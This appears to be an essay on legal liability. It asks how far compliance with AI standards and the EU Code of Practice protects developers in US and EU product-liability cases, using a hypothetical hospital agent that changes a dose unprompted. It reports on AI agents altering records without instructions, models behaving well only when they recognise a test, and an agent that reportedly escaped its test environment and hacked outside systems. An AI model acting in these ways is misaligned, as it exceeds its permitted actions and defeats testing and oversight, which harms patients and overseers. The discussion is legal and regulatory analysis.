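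The ruling is less firm than it looks, because only three of the six justices supported this reasoning. Two dissented. The sixth, Donohue (2023), agreed with the result in a separate opinion, mainly because the manufacturer had never shown the trial judge the standard itself or connected it to any factor the jury had to weigh. Pennsylvania is also one of only two states that take this position, according to Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*.

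Donohue then described how a consensus standard is made, drawing on a Minnesota federal court's findings about ANSI's standard for portable metal ladders. A trade association of ladder makers and suppliers funded the standard. No interest group could hold more than a third of the committee's seats, and the public could comment, but manufacturers checked their own compliance on an honour system. The standard was based on current designs and materials. The court found that the committee had not meant to make any existing type of ladder non-compliant if that ladder's manufacturers had members on the committee. Donohue wondered whether such a standard is more than a stamp of approval on what the industry already does.

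This is one ladder standard, and other committees may be more demanding, but it shows that a standard can lag from the day it is published. If AI companies with seats on a committee protect their existing products in the same way, a faster timetable will not prevent that lag.

California lets juries hear about common practice for a limited purpose. In the California Supreme Court case *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), a driver argued that his Toyota pickup was defective because stability control was not standard equipment. The jury heard that no manufacturer at the time made it standard on pickups, and it found for Toyota. The court upheld the verdict. Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence* (2018) explains that, under the ruling, a manufacturer may use common practice to help show that its product was as safe as it should have been, given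 the feasibility and cost of other designs, but not to show that the manufacturer behaved reasonably.

That distinction makes sense, but it is hard for a jury to follow. If nobody fits a safety device, it may be because the device is expensive or makes the product worse, or because the whole industry has been slow. A jury can't tell which explanation is right just from the fact that nobody fits it.

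In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court also allowed evidence of compliance with a government regulation setting minimum performance criteria for bicycle helmets. Hurwitz and Lu place *Covell* and *Kim* between excluding such evidence and letting it decide the case. *Covell* came before *Sullivan*. Helmets are also a favourable example for a manufacturer because the regulation covered the performance of the helmet itself.

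ISO/IEC 42001 is much less useful for this purpose. It sets requirements for an organisation's management, so a court that followed Mundy's reasoning would have even more reason to exclude the certificate than there was in the scaffold case. Under *Kim*, the hypothetical developer could cite the fact that most companies do not check every action as some evidence that the check is costly or slows the product too much. The certificate adds little to that argument because it does not show what the check would cost or whether it would work. The patient would answer that two companies already use the check, whereas in *Kim* no manufacturer included stability control as standard on its pickups.

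### Punitive damages

Compliance is often more useful against punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish especially bad conduct. The plaintiff has to show something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for other people's safety, and following the relevant standards suggests that the company took safety seriously. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages when the company complied with relevant standards. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), for example, a federal court in Georgia dismissed a punitive damages claim over a forklift that met ANSI and OSHA standards.

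The protection can fail when the company knew more than the standard required it to know. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a 2026 post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, gives three examples of defendants that had followed industry standards:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had actively resisted safer designs for economic reasons.
- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company knew that a risk remained and neither warned people about it nor fixed it.
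- In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer had knowingly done something that put people in danger.

*Moseley* is the most worrying case for the hypothetical developer, whose managers postponed a proposed safer design for commercial reasons. If they also failed to tell the hospital about the risk they had recorded, the case would begin to resemble *Flax*. The certificate might even help the patient, because the risk assessment the developer kept for its auditor would show what the managers knew. The developer could still argue that it made an honest judgement about an uncertain risk, and a record of careful discussion would support that argument better than a one-line note about the release date.

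A lagging standard best protects a company from punishment when the company did not know of anything better. Frontier developers employ many of the people who discover new risks and safeguards, so they will often find it hard to claim that they did not know.

### When federal law blocks the claim

Unlike these doctrines, preemption can stop the patient from suing. Congress may expressly displace a state claim, as it did for the medical devices in *Riegel*. A court can also find preemption implied if a company could not obey both federal and state law, if the state claim would obstruct a federal purpose, or if federal regulation leaves no room for state law in that field.

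In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked an airbag claim because it would have obstructed a federal purpose, which was to preserve the choice of restraints that the regulator had given manufacturers. The Court did so even though federal vehicle safety law preserves ordinary liability for companies that comply with its standards. It was concerned about the confusion and occasional danger that "too many different safety-standard cooks" could create.

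Detailed federal regulation does not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an inadequate drug warning even though a federal agency regulated the drug's labelling. A lagging standard is more likely to protect a developer if the regulator decided that companies should be free to choose among several options, including older ones, than if it only set a minimum.

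The developer in the hypothetical case could not rely on *Geier*. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary document from private bodies, and no federal agency decided that developers should be free to leave out the check. Suppose instead that a federal regulator approved three ways of supervising AI agents and let developers choose freely among them, to see which worked best. A developer that used the weakest method could argue that the patient's claim would defeat the regulator's plan. That argument might still work years later, when everyone knew the method was poor, unless the regulator had updated its list.

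### Are AI frameworks becoming the baseline for reasonable care?

Fryc argues in a post that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming legal requirements in practice. He says that courts already use them to define the standard of care, even in places without AI legislation, and that following widely adopted standards can decide most strict liability cases about AI. Some states have also begun to refer to such frameworks in their statutes, which is a separate source of protection.

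His authorities do not fully support his claim about negligence. The two cases he cites on the standard of care, one involving a school district and the other a cruise line, date from 2000 and 2012, well before either framework existed. According to the passage he quotes from the second, advisory guidelines are admissible but "not conclusive", which is the ordinary rule. His prediction about strict liability also goes too far. He acknowledges that a minority of states do not consider industry standards in such cases, but even where courts admit them, compliance does not normally settle whether a product was defective.

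Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI frameworks mainly as evidence, which experts will use to explain competent development and both sides will use to argue about which precautions were feasible. Hurwitz and Lu also say that AI standards may deserve less weight than older ones. Custom is persuasive largely because it reflects what a trade has learned from experience, and a new standard for a new technology has little experience behind it.

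This second view fits existing law better, but Fryc may be right about the minimum that juries will come to expect. A developer with no organised way of managing risks would look bad beside competitors that have one, and its lawyers would struggle to explain why it ignored a well-known framework. If courts use the frameworks this way, the frameworks will put pressure on the least careful companies without protecting the others from claims about a missing safeguard.

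Evidence can be worth money even if it does not decide a case. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification reduces the developer's chance of losing a $20 million claim from 60 percent to 50 percent. That saves $2 million in expected damages, which is probably enough to justify getting certified. The developer still faces $10 million in expected damages, which it could reduce only by preventing the accident or improving the rest of its defence.

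The behavior of juries and trial judges is the least certain part of this question. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that courts may be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, particularly when the alternative is an open-ended argument about how to build a frontier model. Even if a judge correctly instructs the jury that compliance is not conclusive, jurors could still rely mostly on the certificate because it is the only document in the case that they understand.

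## Can a developer plead that nobody knew better at the time?

A developer can plead that nobody knew better at the time, but the argument is weaker than it sounds, and following a standard does little to support it. In the US, it works best against negligence claims, where the plaintiff has to show that a careful company would have recognised the danger. EU product liability law has a specific defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but it holds producers to the most advanced research they could have found, whatever their competitors were doing.

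### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers often put this argument in terms of the "state of the art", which can mean what companies in the industry commonly did, what engineers could feasibly have built, or what scientists could have discovered. In the earlier example of the hospital agent that changed a patient's dose unprompted, suppose that most developers sold such agents without a second model to check each action, that two rivals used one, and that researchers had already published examples of agents altering records unprompted.

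| Meaning of "state of the art" | Facts in the hospital case | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice in the industry | Most developers had no check | Developer |
| What was technically feasible | Two rivals had a working check | Patient |
| What science could have discovered | Published research described the behaviour | Patient |

If no rival had managed to build a check, feasibility would also favour the developer, but the published research would still favour the patient. Frontier developers may often be in that position, because researchers can describe a kind of misbehaviour before anyone knows how to stop it.

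A consensus standard is mainly evidence of common practice, so it should count for less when the question is feasibility or discoverability. The parties don't always distinguish these meanings of "state of the art". In *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc*, a case about a construction lift, Bye (2008) remarked in a footnote that an expert witness had created some confusion. The expert used the phrase to mean that a safer design was available and affordable, but it is also the name of a defence to negligence claims.

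### Standards published after the product

When a committee finally publishes a better standard, people injured by an older product will want to cite it. Whether it helps them depends on what they are trying to prove.

In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's supreme court considered whether a standard that IEEE published in 1975 showed what the industry knew in 1974. As Hurwitz and Lu describe the decision, the standard could not by itself prove that the knowledge was already widespread a year earlier. Knowledge is essential to a design claim in Mississippi. Under the rule set out in a 2002 bill in the Mississippi Legislature, the manufacturer must have known or had reason to know about the danger, and a feasible alternative design must have existed that would probably have prevented the harm.

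The court's caution is reasonable, since a committee may be the first to bring scattered findings together. But a slow committee also produces evidence of what was known before the standard was finished. The draft of EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard, went to public enquiry in October 2025, nine months before CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard. Someone injured in January 2026 could cite that draft instead of inferring earlier knowledge from the finished text. For the same reason, a long drafting period makes it harder for a company with a seat on the committee to claim that the published standard surprised it.

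A plaintiff also does not always have to show that knowledge was widespread. The model jury charge published by New Jersey Courts quotes a rule that holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in the field, who should keep up with scientific advances. For a frontier developer, those advances would presumably include published alignment research.

*Sappington* allowed a different use of a later standard. In 2001 Doyle Sappington was working on a parking garage when he reversed a scissors lift, with its platform raised to about 26 feet, into a hole in the concrete floor. The lift tipped over and he died of his injuries. Skyjack had built the lift in 1995, and it met ANSI's 1990 standard. In 1997 Skyjack began producing a model with bars that drop close to the ground to keep the lift upright if a wheel falls into a hole. ANSI's 1999 standard then introduced a test in which the tester drives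 the raised lift at full speed into a hole four inches deep.

The trial judge would not let the family's expert rely on the 1999 standard, because nobody in 1995 could have followed it. Bye agreed that the standard could not prove what the state of the art had been in 1995, but held that it could help prove that the safer design was feasible. The newer lift had passed the 1999 test, whose conditions were at least as severe as those of the accident. The family also had evidence from the right period. Another manufacturer had offered similar protection since 1987, and Skyjack had discussed the need for it in its own memos from January 1995. The appeals court reversed the judgment for Skyjack and sent the case back.

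Skyjack's compliance with the 1990 standard did not protect it at that stage, partly because this was a strict liability claim under Missouri law. In *Larry Dwayne Ormsby v. Central Mine Equipment Co* (posted on Ott Law's site), a Missouri appeals court called the manufacturer's knowledge irrelevant to a basic strict liability claim, although a plaintiff must prove it to get punitive damages. In *Johnson v. Hannibal Mower Corp* (1984), the Missouri Court of Appeals overturned a verdict for a mower manufacturer because jurors had heard that the mower met ANSI standards and could easily have concluded that it was safe.

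Some courts restrict this argument further. *In Re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases* describes a test, taken from a California decision, that judges a product with hindsight and requires the defendant to prove that the product is not defective. Under that test, the defendant may gain nothing by showing that nobody knew of the danger when it sold the product.

Suppose a standard published in 2029 requires a second model to check every action of a medical agent, and the hospital patient was injured in 2027. Under *Fillingane*, the standard would not by itself prove what developers knew in 2027, but under *Sappington* it might help prove that they could have built the check. The patient's expert could attach the check to a stored copy of the 2027 agent and see whether it blocks the changed dose. But if the check depends on a far more capable model than anyone had in 2027, the experiment proves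 little. In *Sappington*, by contrast, the safer lift came only two years after the one that tipped over, and a competitor had used the same idea for years.

### What a producer is presumed to know in the EU

EU product liability is strict, but producers have several defences. One is the development risk defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which excuses a producer that proves that, when it put the product on the market, science and technology were not advanced enough "to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so its text does not cover a producer that could have discovered the defect but not cured it.

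The United Kingdom, then a member state, put the defence into national law in different words. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 excused a producer if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording would excuse companies that had merely taken their industry's usual precautions, and so turned strict liability into negligence.

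In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the defence as depending on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time, from any field, rather than on the practices and safety standards of the producer's own industry. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, regardless of what it actually knew. But the knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

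The Commission nevertheless lost. The British wording did not limit what knowledge counted, and it left the burden of proof on the producer. The Act also required British courts to interpret it in line with the directive, and the Commission could not cite a judgment that had failed to do so. The United Kingdom kept its wording, but its courts had to apply the stricter European test.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore almost irrelevant to this defence. If a paper published in January shows how to discover a defect and the developer releases its model in June, the law presumes that the developer knew of the defect, even if no standard mentions it and no competitor tests for it. Slow standards give the developer no protection here, because the court compares the developer's knowledge with the research, not with the standard.

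The condition that knowledge be accessible could matter a great deal in AI, where companies keep much of their research private. The Court left the difficult cases to national courts. A published paper is plainly accessible to a frontier developer, while a rival's confidential test results presumably are not. A developer would struggle to argue that its own unpublished results were inaccessible.

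### How software updates extend the relevant time

Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, describes the defence as one of the pillars of product liability law. The EU kept the defence when it replaced the 1985 directive, but changed the period that counts. The new version is in Article 11(1)(e) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The new directive covers products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, though there was uncertainty about what counted as a "product" under it, according to the new directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces.

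The producer must still prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The text now refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, which confirms what the Court decided in 1997. The larger change is to the relevant time, which now includes the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else.

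Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 with a defect that no known method can detect. In September, researchers publish a test that can detect it. In January 2028, the model injures someone.

- If only the release date counted, as under the 1985 directive, the defence would succeed, because nobody could have found the defect in March 2027.
- Under the new directive the defence would probably fail, because the developer could still update the model in January 2028, and the September test was public by then.

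The article gives the developer no extra time to write and install a fix.

No court has yet decided whether a developer only has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable at release. A developer might argue that this is enough because the text joins the release date and the period of control with "or". That reading would make the words about the period of control almost pointless for software. It also fits badly with the rest of the directive, under which a manufacturer that keeps control can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was a missing safety update.

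Manufacturers of older kinds of products usually give up control of them permanently. In a drilling-rig negligence case that reached the Tenth Circuit (2014), the trial judge excluded evidence of events after 1992, when the manufacturer last had control of the rig. The injured man's lawyers therefore could not ask witnesses about a fatal accident with one of the company's drills in 2008. Under the EU rule, a developer that runs its model on its own servers has no such cut-off until it withdraws the model. The cut-off is less clear for a commercial model that customers download, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

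Some member states do not allow the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive, while Spain did so for food and medicines and France for products made from the human body. States that want to keep such rules have until 9 December 2026 to notify the Commission, so the list under the new directive is not yet settled. A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, and it must show that the exclusion is proportionate and in the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. In principle, a state could remove the defence for frontier models this way.

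### Known risks that nobody can detect

The 1997 judgment left open what happens when everyone knows about a risk but nobody can tell which products carry it. England's High Court faced that question in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. According to the judgment, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, their claims covered transfusions from 1 March 1988, the day the Consumer Protection Act came into force.

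Both sides accepted that the existence of the virus in blood was common knowledge at all the relevant times, but the authority could not identify the infected bags. It relied on the development risk defence, which Mr Justice Burton rejected. According to Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, he reasoned that once a producer knows or should know about a defect, it continues to produce at its own risk. Nobody could detect the defect in an individual product, but CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that this did not matter. The claimants were entitled to compensation, which Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* puts at more than £6 million.

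Burton also held that a court deciding whether the blood was defective should not consider whether the producer could have avoided the risk or what tests it could have used. The judges in two later English cases about hip implants, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), disagreed. Those judgments concerned the meaning of a defect, so they left his answer on the development risk defence in place. Courts in the EU do not have to follow an English trial judge, but his reading fits the text of the directive, which excuses ignorance of a defect and does not mention an inability to prevent it.

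The result may seem harsh on a blood service, which can hardly stop supplying hospitals while it waits for a better test. A frontier developer, however, can usually postpone a release or keep an agent away from medication orders until it has better evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Misbehaviour that developers have already described

Developers often publish the failures they find. Suppose the hospital agent's developer wrote in the system card that the agent occasionally changed records without instructions, and that the developer had made this rarer but could not eliminate it. The agent then changes the patient's dose. On Burton's reasoning, the developer is in much the same position as the blood authority, because it knew that some of the agent's actions would be harmful, but not which ones.

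The system card would be convenient evidence for the patient, but not essential. A university's paper about the same behaviour in similar agents could defeat the defence just as well, because the law presumes that the developer knew about accessible research. A developer would therefore not preserve the defence by keeping quiet about a risk that others have already published.

The developer's best reply is that the general risk was known but this specific failure could not have been discovered. The directive is concerned with the defect that caused the damage, and "AI agents sometimes misbehave" hardly describes a defect. If such a broad warning could defeat the defence, no AI developer could ever use it, yet the EU kept the defence in a directive that expressly covers software. In addition, hepatitis C was a single hazard that caused a recognised disease, while misalignment covers many behaviours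 that may have little in common.

How well this defence works should depend on what was new about the failure. If the agent raised the dose because of an unusual phrase in a nurse's note, only the trigger was new, since the system card had already described the agent changing records without instructions. Not knowing the trigger is like not knowing which bag of blood is infected. The developer would have a better case if its agent and another company's pharmacy agent had gradually developed a shorthand for their messages, and one of them had misread it as an order. If nobody had described anything like that, and no published method could have revealed it, the defence might succeed.

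The developer would have to prove this, perhaps by keeping a copy of the model and asking independent experts to apply the test methods that were available at the time. If one of those methods exposed the failure, the defence would be in serious trouble. Rarity would not be enough. Suppose that the agent makes the harmful change once in every 100,000 similar tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but with 300,000 tasks the chance is:

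1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 95 percent

Article 11(1)(e) does not mention the cost of testing. A developer that stopped at 1,000 tasks to save money would struggle to show that the defect could not have been discovered. In a US negligence case, however, a jury could consider the cost.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in the hospital. A model that recognises tests might behave well in all 300,000 tasks, which would be good evidence that the available methods could not have found the failure. But testers have already reported publicly that some models suspect they are being evaluated, so the patient could answer that the developer knew its tests might miss this kind of behaviour and released the agent anyway. A court that agreed with Burton would probably side with the patient if researchers had already described the behaviour, and might hesitate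 if they had not.

The developer could also deny that the agent was defective. Under EU law, the patient has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The developer could reply that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot that gets a date wrong than for a hospital agent that changes doses on its own.

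On the same facts, the developer would often do better in the United States. In Mississippi, for instance, the system card would help the patient prove that the developer knew about the danger. But the patient would also have to prove that a feasible alternative design existed, and there may be none if nobody knows how to prevent the behaviour. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient's best argument might be that a careful company would not have given this agent control over medication.

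## What does conformity with a standard achieve under EU law?

Conformity with a harmonised standard helps a developer substantially with EU regulators but only modestly in a civil court. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows such a standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The rules on compensating injured people contain no similar presumption. Frontier developers can't use the AI Act's presumption yet, because no harmonised standard covers their models. Most of the large ones have instead signed a Code of Practice, which has a weaker legal effect but requires more of them.

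### How the presumption of conformity works

Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to it are presumed to comply with the law, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty in question (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). A company that follows EN 18286, the quality management standard, still has to show by other means that its system is accurate or secure.

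According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Suppose a cited standard required makers of diagnostic software to test it on 10,000 scans, and a company did so and passed. An authority with doubts would have to show that the company had misapplied the standard or that the software still didn't meet the Act's requirements. Without the standard, the company would have to explain why its own choice of test was good enough.

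Authorities keep some powers even over products that conform to a standard. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or safety, a national authority can require the company to deal with the risk. If the Commission evaluates a frontier model and finds cause for serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk.

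Member states and the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. They must explain in detail why it does not fully meet the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives and then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Researchers, competitors and injured people have no right to start this procedure, but they can take their evidence to a member state's government.

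Under Article 40, a standard continues to give a presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws or replaces its citation, even if better methods have appeared. Companies that follow an outdated standard therefore have some protection in the EU that they would not have in most US courts, because the authority has to prove that the old method is no longer enough.

### If no standard arrives

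The Commission can write technical rules, called common specifications, but only as a last resort. The European Commission's *Article 41* lists the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and either no standards body accepted the request or the standard was late, did not match the request, or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

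A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but the Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a harmonised standard covering the same duties. A company that prefers its own method to a common specification must justify that method as at least equivalent.

For high-risk systems, the missed deadlines meet one of these conditions, but the remaining drafts may be too far along for the Commission to meet the last one. The Commission can't use Article 41 for frontier models because it has never requested a standard for them. Under Article 56, however, it can set common rules itself if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, finds the Code of Practice inadequate. That would probably be much faster than requesting a standard and waiting for a missed deadline before using Article 41.

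### What signing the Code of Practice does

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

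Under both articles, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Independent experts wrote the current Code, which the Commission published in July 2025 and judged adequate that August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

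European Parliament Research confirms that only harmonised standards can provide the presumption of conformity, so signing does not bring it. Signing still has practical benefits, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

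In practice, the AI Office may also judge companies that have not signed the Code against it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

The Code's legal status is slightly unclear. The original Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that power with a duty to assess the Code and publish the result. But Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, and no court has yet had to decide whether the published assessment counts as approval.

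### A duty that moves with the research

The Code's chapter on safety and security differs from an ordinary standard because many of its duties refer to the state of the art. The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Signatories promise a state-of-the-art safety framework, which they must review at least once a year, and evaluations that are at least state of the art.

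Signatories to the Code must also use evaluation methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers. A signatory would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring signs that a model suspects it is being tested, such as those the UK AI Security Institute saw in Claude Mythos 5.2. The duty covers that finding without any amendment to the Code.

This approach is weak because developers largely decide for themselves what the state of the art is. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance. For example, deciding when to stop testing affects safety, but providers don't have to disclose that decision as a judgement. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let outsiders compare them without forcing every company to choose the same way.

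Official guidance can leave less room for self-serving interpretations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, covers one of the Code's commitments and includes a checklist for deciding who inside a company is responsible for which risks. The Commission can revise such guidance without a committee ballot.

A harmonised standard for frontier models could therefore weaken the developer's duty in practice. Instead of promising to keep up with research, developers would follow a fixed text and be presumed to comply. The committee could try to write "state of the art" into the standard too, but the Commission's checklist for AI standards calls for reproducible tests and no arbitrary choices, and such an open-ended phrase would have trouble meeting either requirement.

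### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), evaluators can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

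So far, the publicly reported steps are requests for information. The first went out on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced closer questioning because of two incidents last summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted on Euronext said both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the companies also handed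 over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

In November the Commission contacted both companies again. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office could ask about this problem even though no harmonised standard covers it.

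It is less clear whether the Act covers these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers laboratory tests. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that companies use only internally, and tests them against the exceptions. If the narrow reading prevails, the Act would do little to regulate the stage at which developers do much of their alignment work, except through signatories' commitments under the Code.

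Civil society groups want stricter enforcement from the AI Office. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

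### How a civil court decides whether a model was defective

None of these powers compensates an injured person. The main EU law for that is Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or less safe than the law requires. A developer that meets every legal requirement can therefore still lose if its model is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

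Courts must consider all the circumstances, including relevant product safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. Conformity with a standard can be evidence in that assessment. In *Wilkes v DePuy*, an English hip-implant case, the judge thought compliance with mandatory standards could carry considerable weight because a regulator had set them at a level it considered safe, but he did not treat compliance as a complete defence. Compliance with a voluntary standard that no regulator has backed should carry less weight.

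Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. In the earlier example of the hospital agent that changed a patient's dose, the patient could not win just by showing that two rivals used a second model to check each action. But this evidence could still help show the level of safety that people were entitled to expect from such an agent.

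Normally the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier in several situations:

- The court presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred.
- It also presumes one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce.
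- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, including the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory requirement. Meeting the requirement does not create a presumption that the product was safe.

Delays in producing standards led the EU to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which weakens the first presumption. Until those duties apply, injured people can't rely on a breach of them to trigger the presumption. They might rely on Article 55 instead, but a developer could reply that it is meant to protect the public from large-scale harm rather than to prevent individual injuries, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose.

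A claimant who wants to prove carelessness has to use national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants get evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

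Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Some have been slow. Germany's government approved its bill only in December 2025, a year after the directive entered into force. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an old statute may leave them little room.

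### Why following a standard does not satisfy the compliance defence

Under a defence in Article 11 that seems relevant to standards, the developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The words "due to" mean that the law must have caused the defect, so that the developer could not have avoided the defect while obeying the law.

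Suppose a statute required every hospital agent to wait for a doctor's confirmation before changing a dose, and a patient died in an emergency during the wait. If the delay made the agent defective, the developer could attribute the defect to the statute. Now suppose a harmonised standard lists ten tests, and the developer runs them all, but none would reveal that the agent changes doses without being asked. The developer could not attribute that defect to the standard, which neither required the behaviour nor prevented further testing.

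A second obstacle is that harmonised standards are voluntary. A developer may meet the Act's requirements in some other way, so the standard is not itself a legal requirement. The Code of Practice is voluntary too. Even a mandatory rule does not help a developer if it only sets a minimum that the developer was free to exceed.

A developer might answer that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice said in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) in 2016. In that case, an Irish builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. Repairs cost more than €1.5 million, and the builder sued the supplier. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

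The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Commission requests it, supervises its preparation and gives it legal effect by citing it. But the Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the goods were of merchantable quality or fit for their purpose under ordinary sales law. The presumption was meant to help products move freely between member states, not to settle private disputes. The case concerned a contract and an older law on construction products, so it does not directly decide a claim about AI, but its reasoning suggests that a developer could not simply rely on Article 40's presumption in a patient's lawsuit.

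The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), was about who may read the standards. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these documents and claim copyright in them. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in letting people see the standards because they are part of EU law. The ruling should help an injured person check whether a developer did what its standard required.

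The judgment also described harmonised standards as generally voluntary, while recognising that a company may find any other route to compliance difficult or expensive. The nickel standard was an exception, because EU chemicals law required companies to use its test methods. If the EU did the same with an AI standard, a developer would have a better argument that the standard was a legal requirement. The developer would still have to prove that obeying the standard caused the defect.

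### One model, two routes

Suppose a developer signs the Code and releases its hospital agent, built on its own frontier model, in March 2027. In September, researchers publish a test that reveals when agents change medical records without being instructed to. The developer does not run it. In January 2028 the agent changes a patient's dose, and the patient is badly injured.

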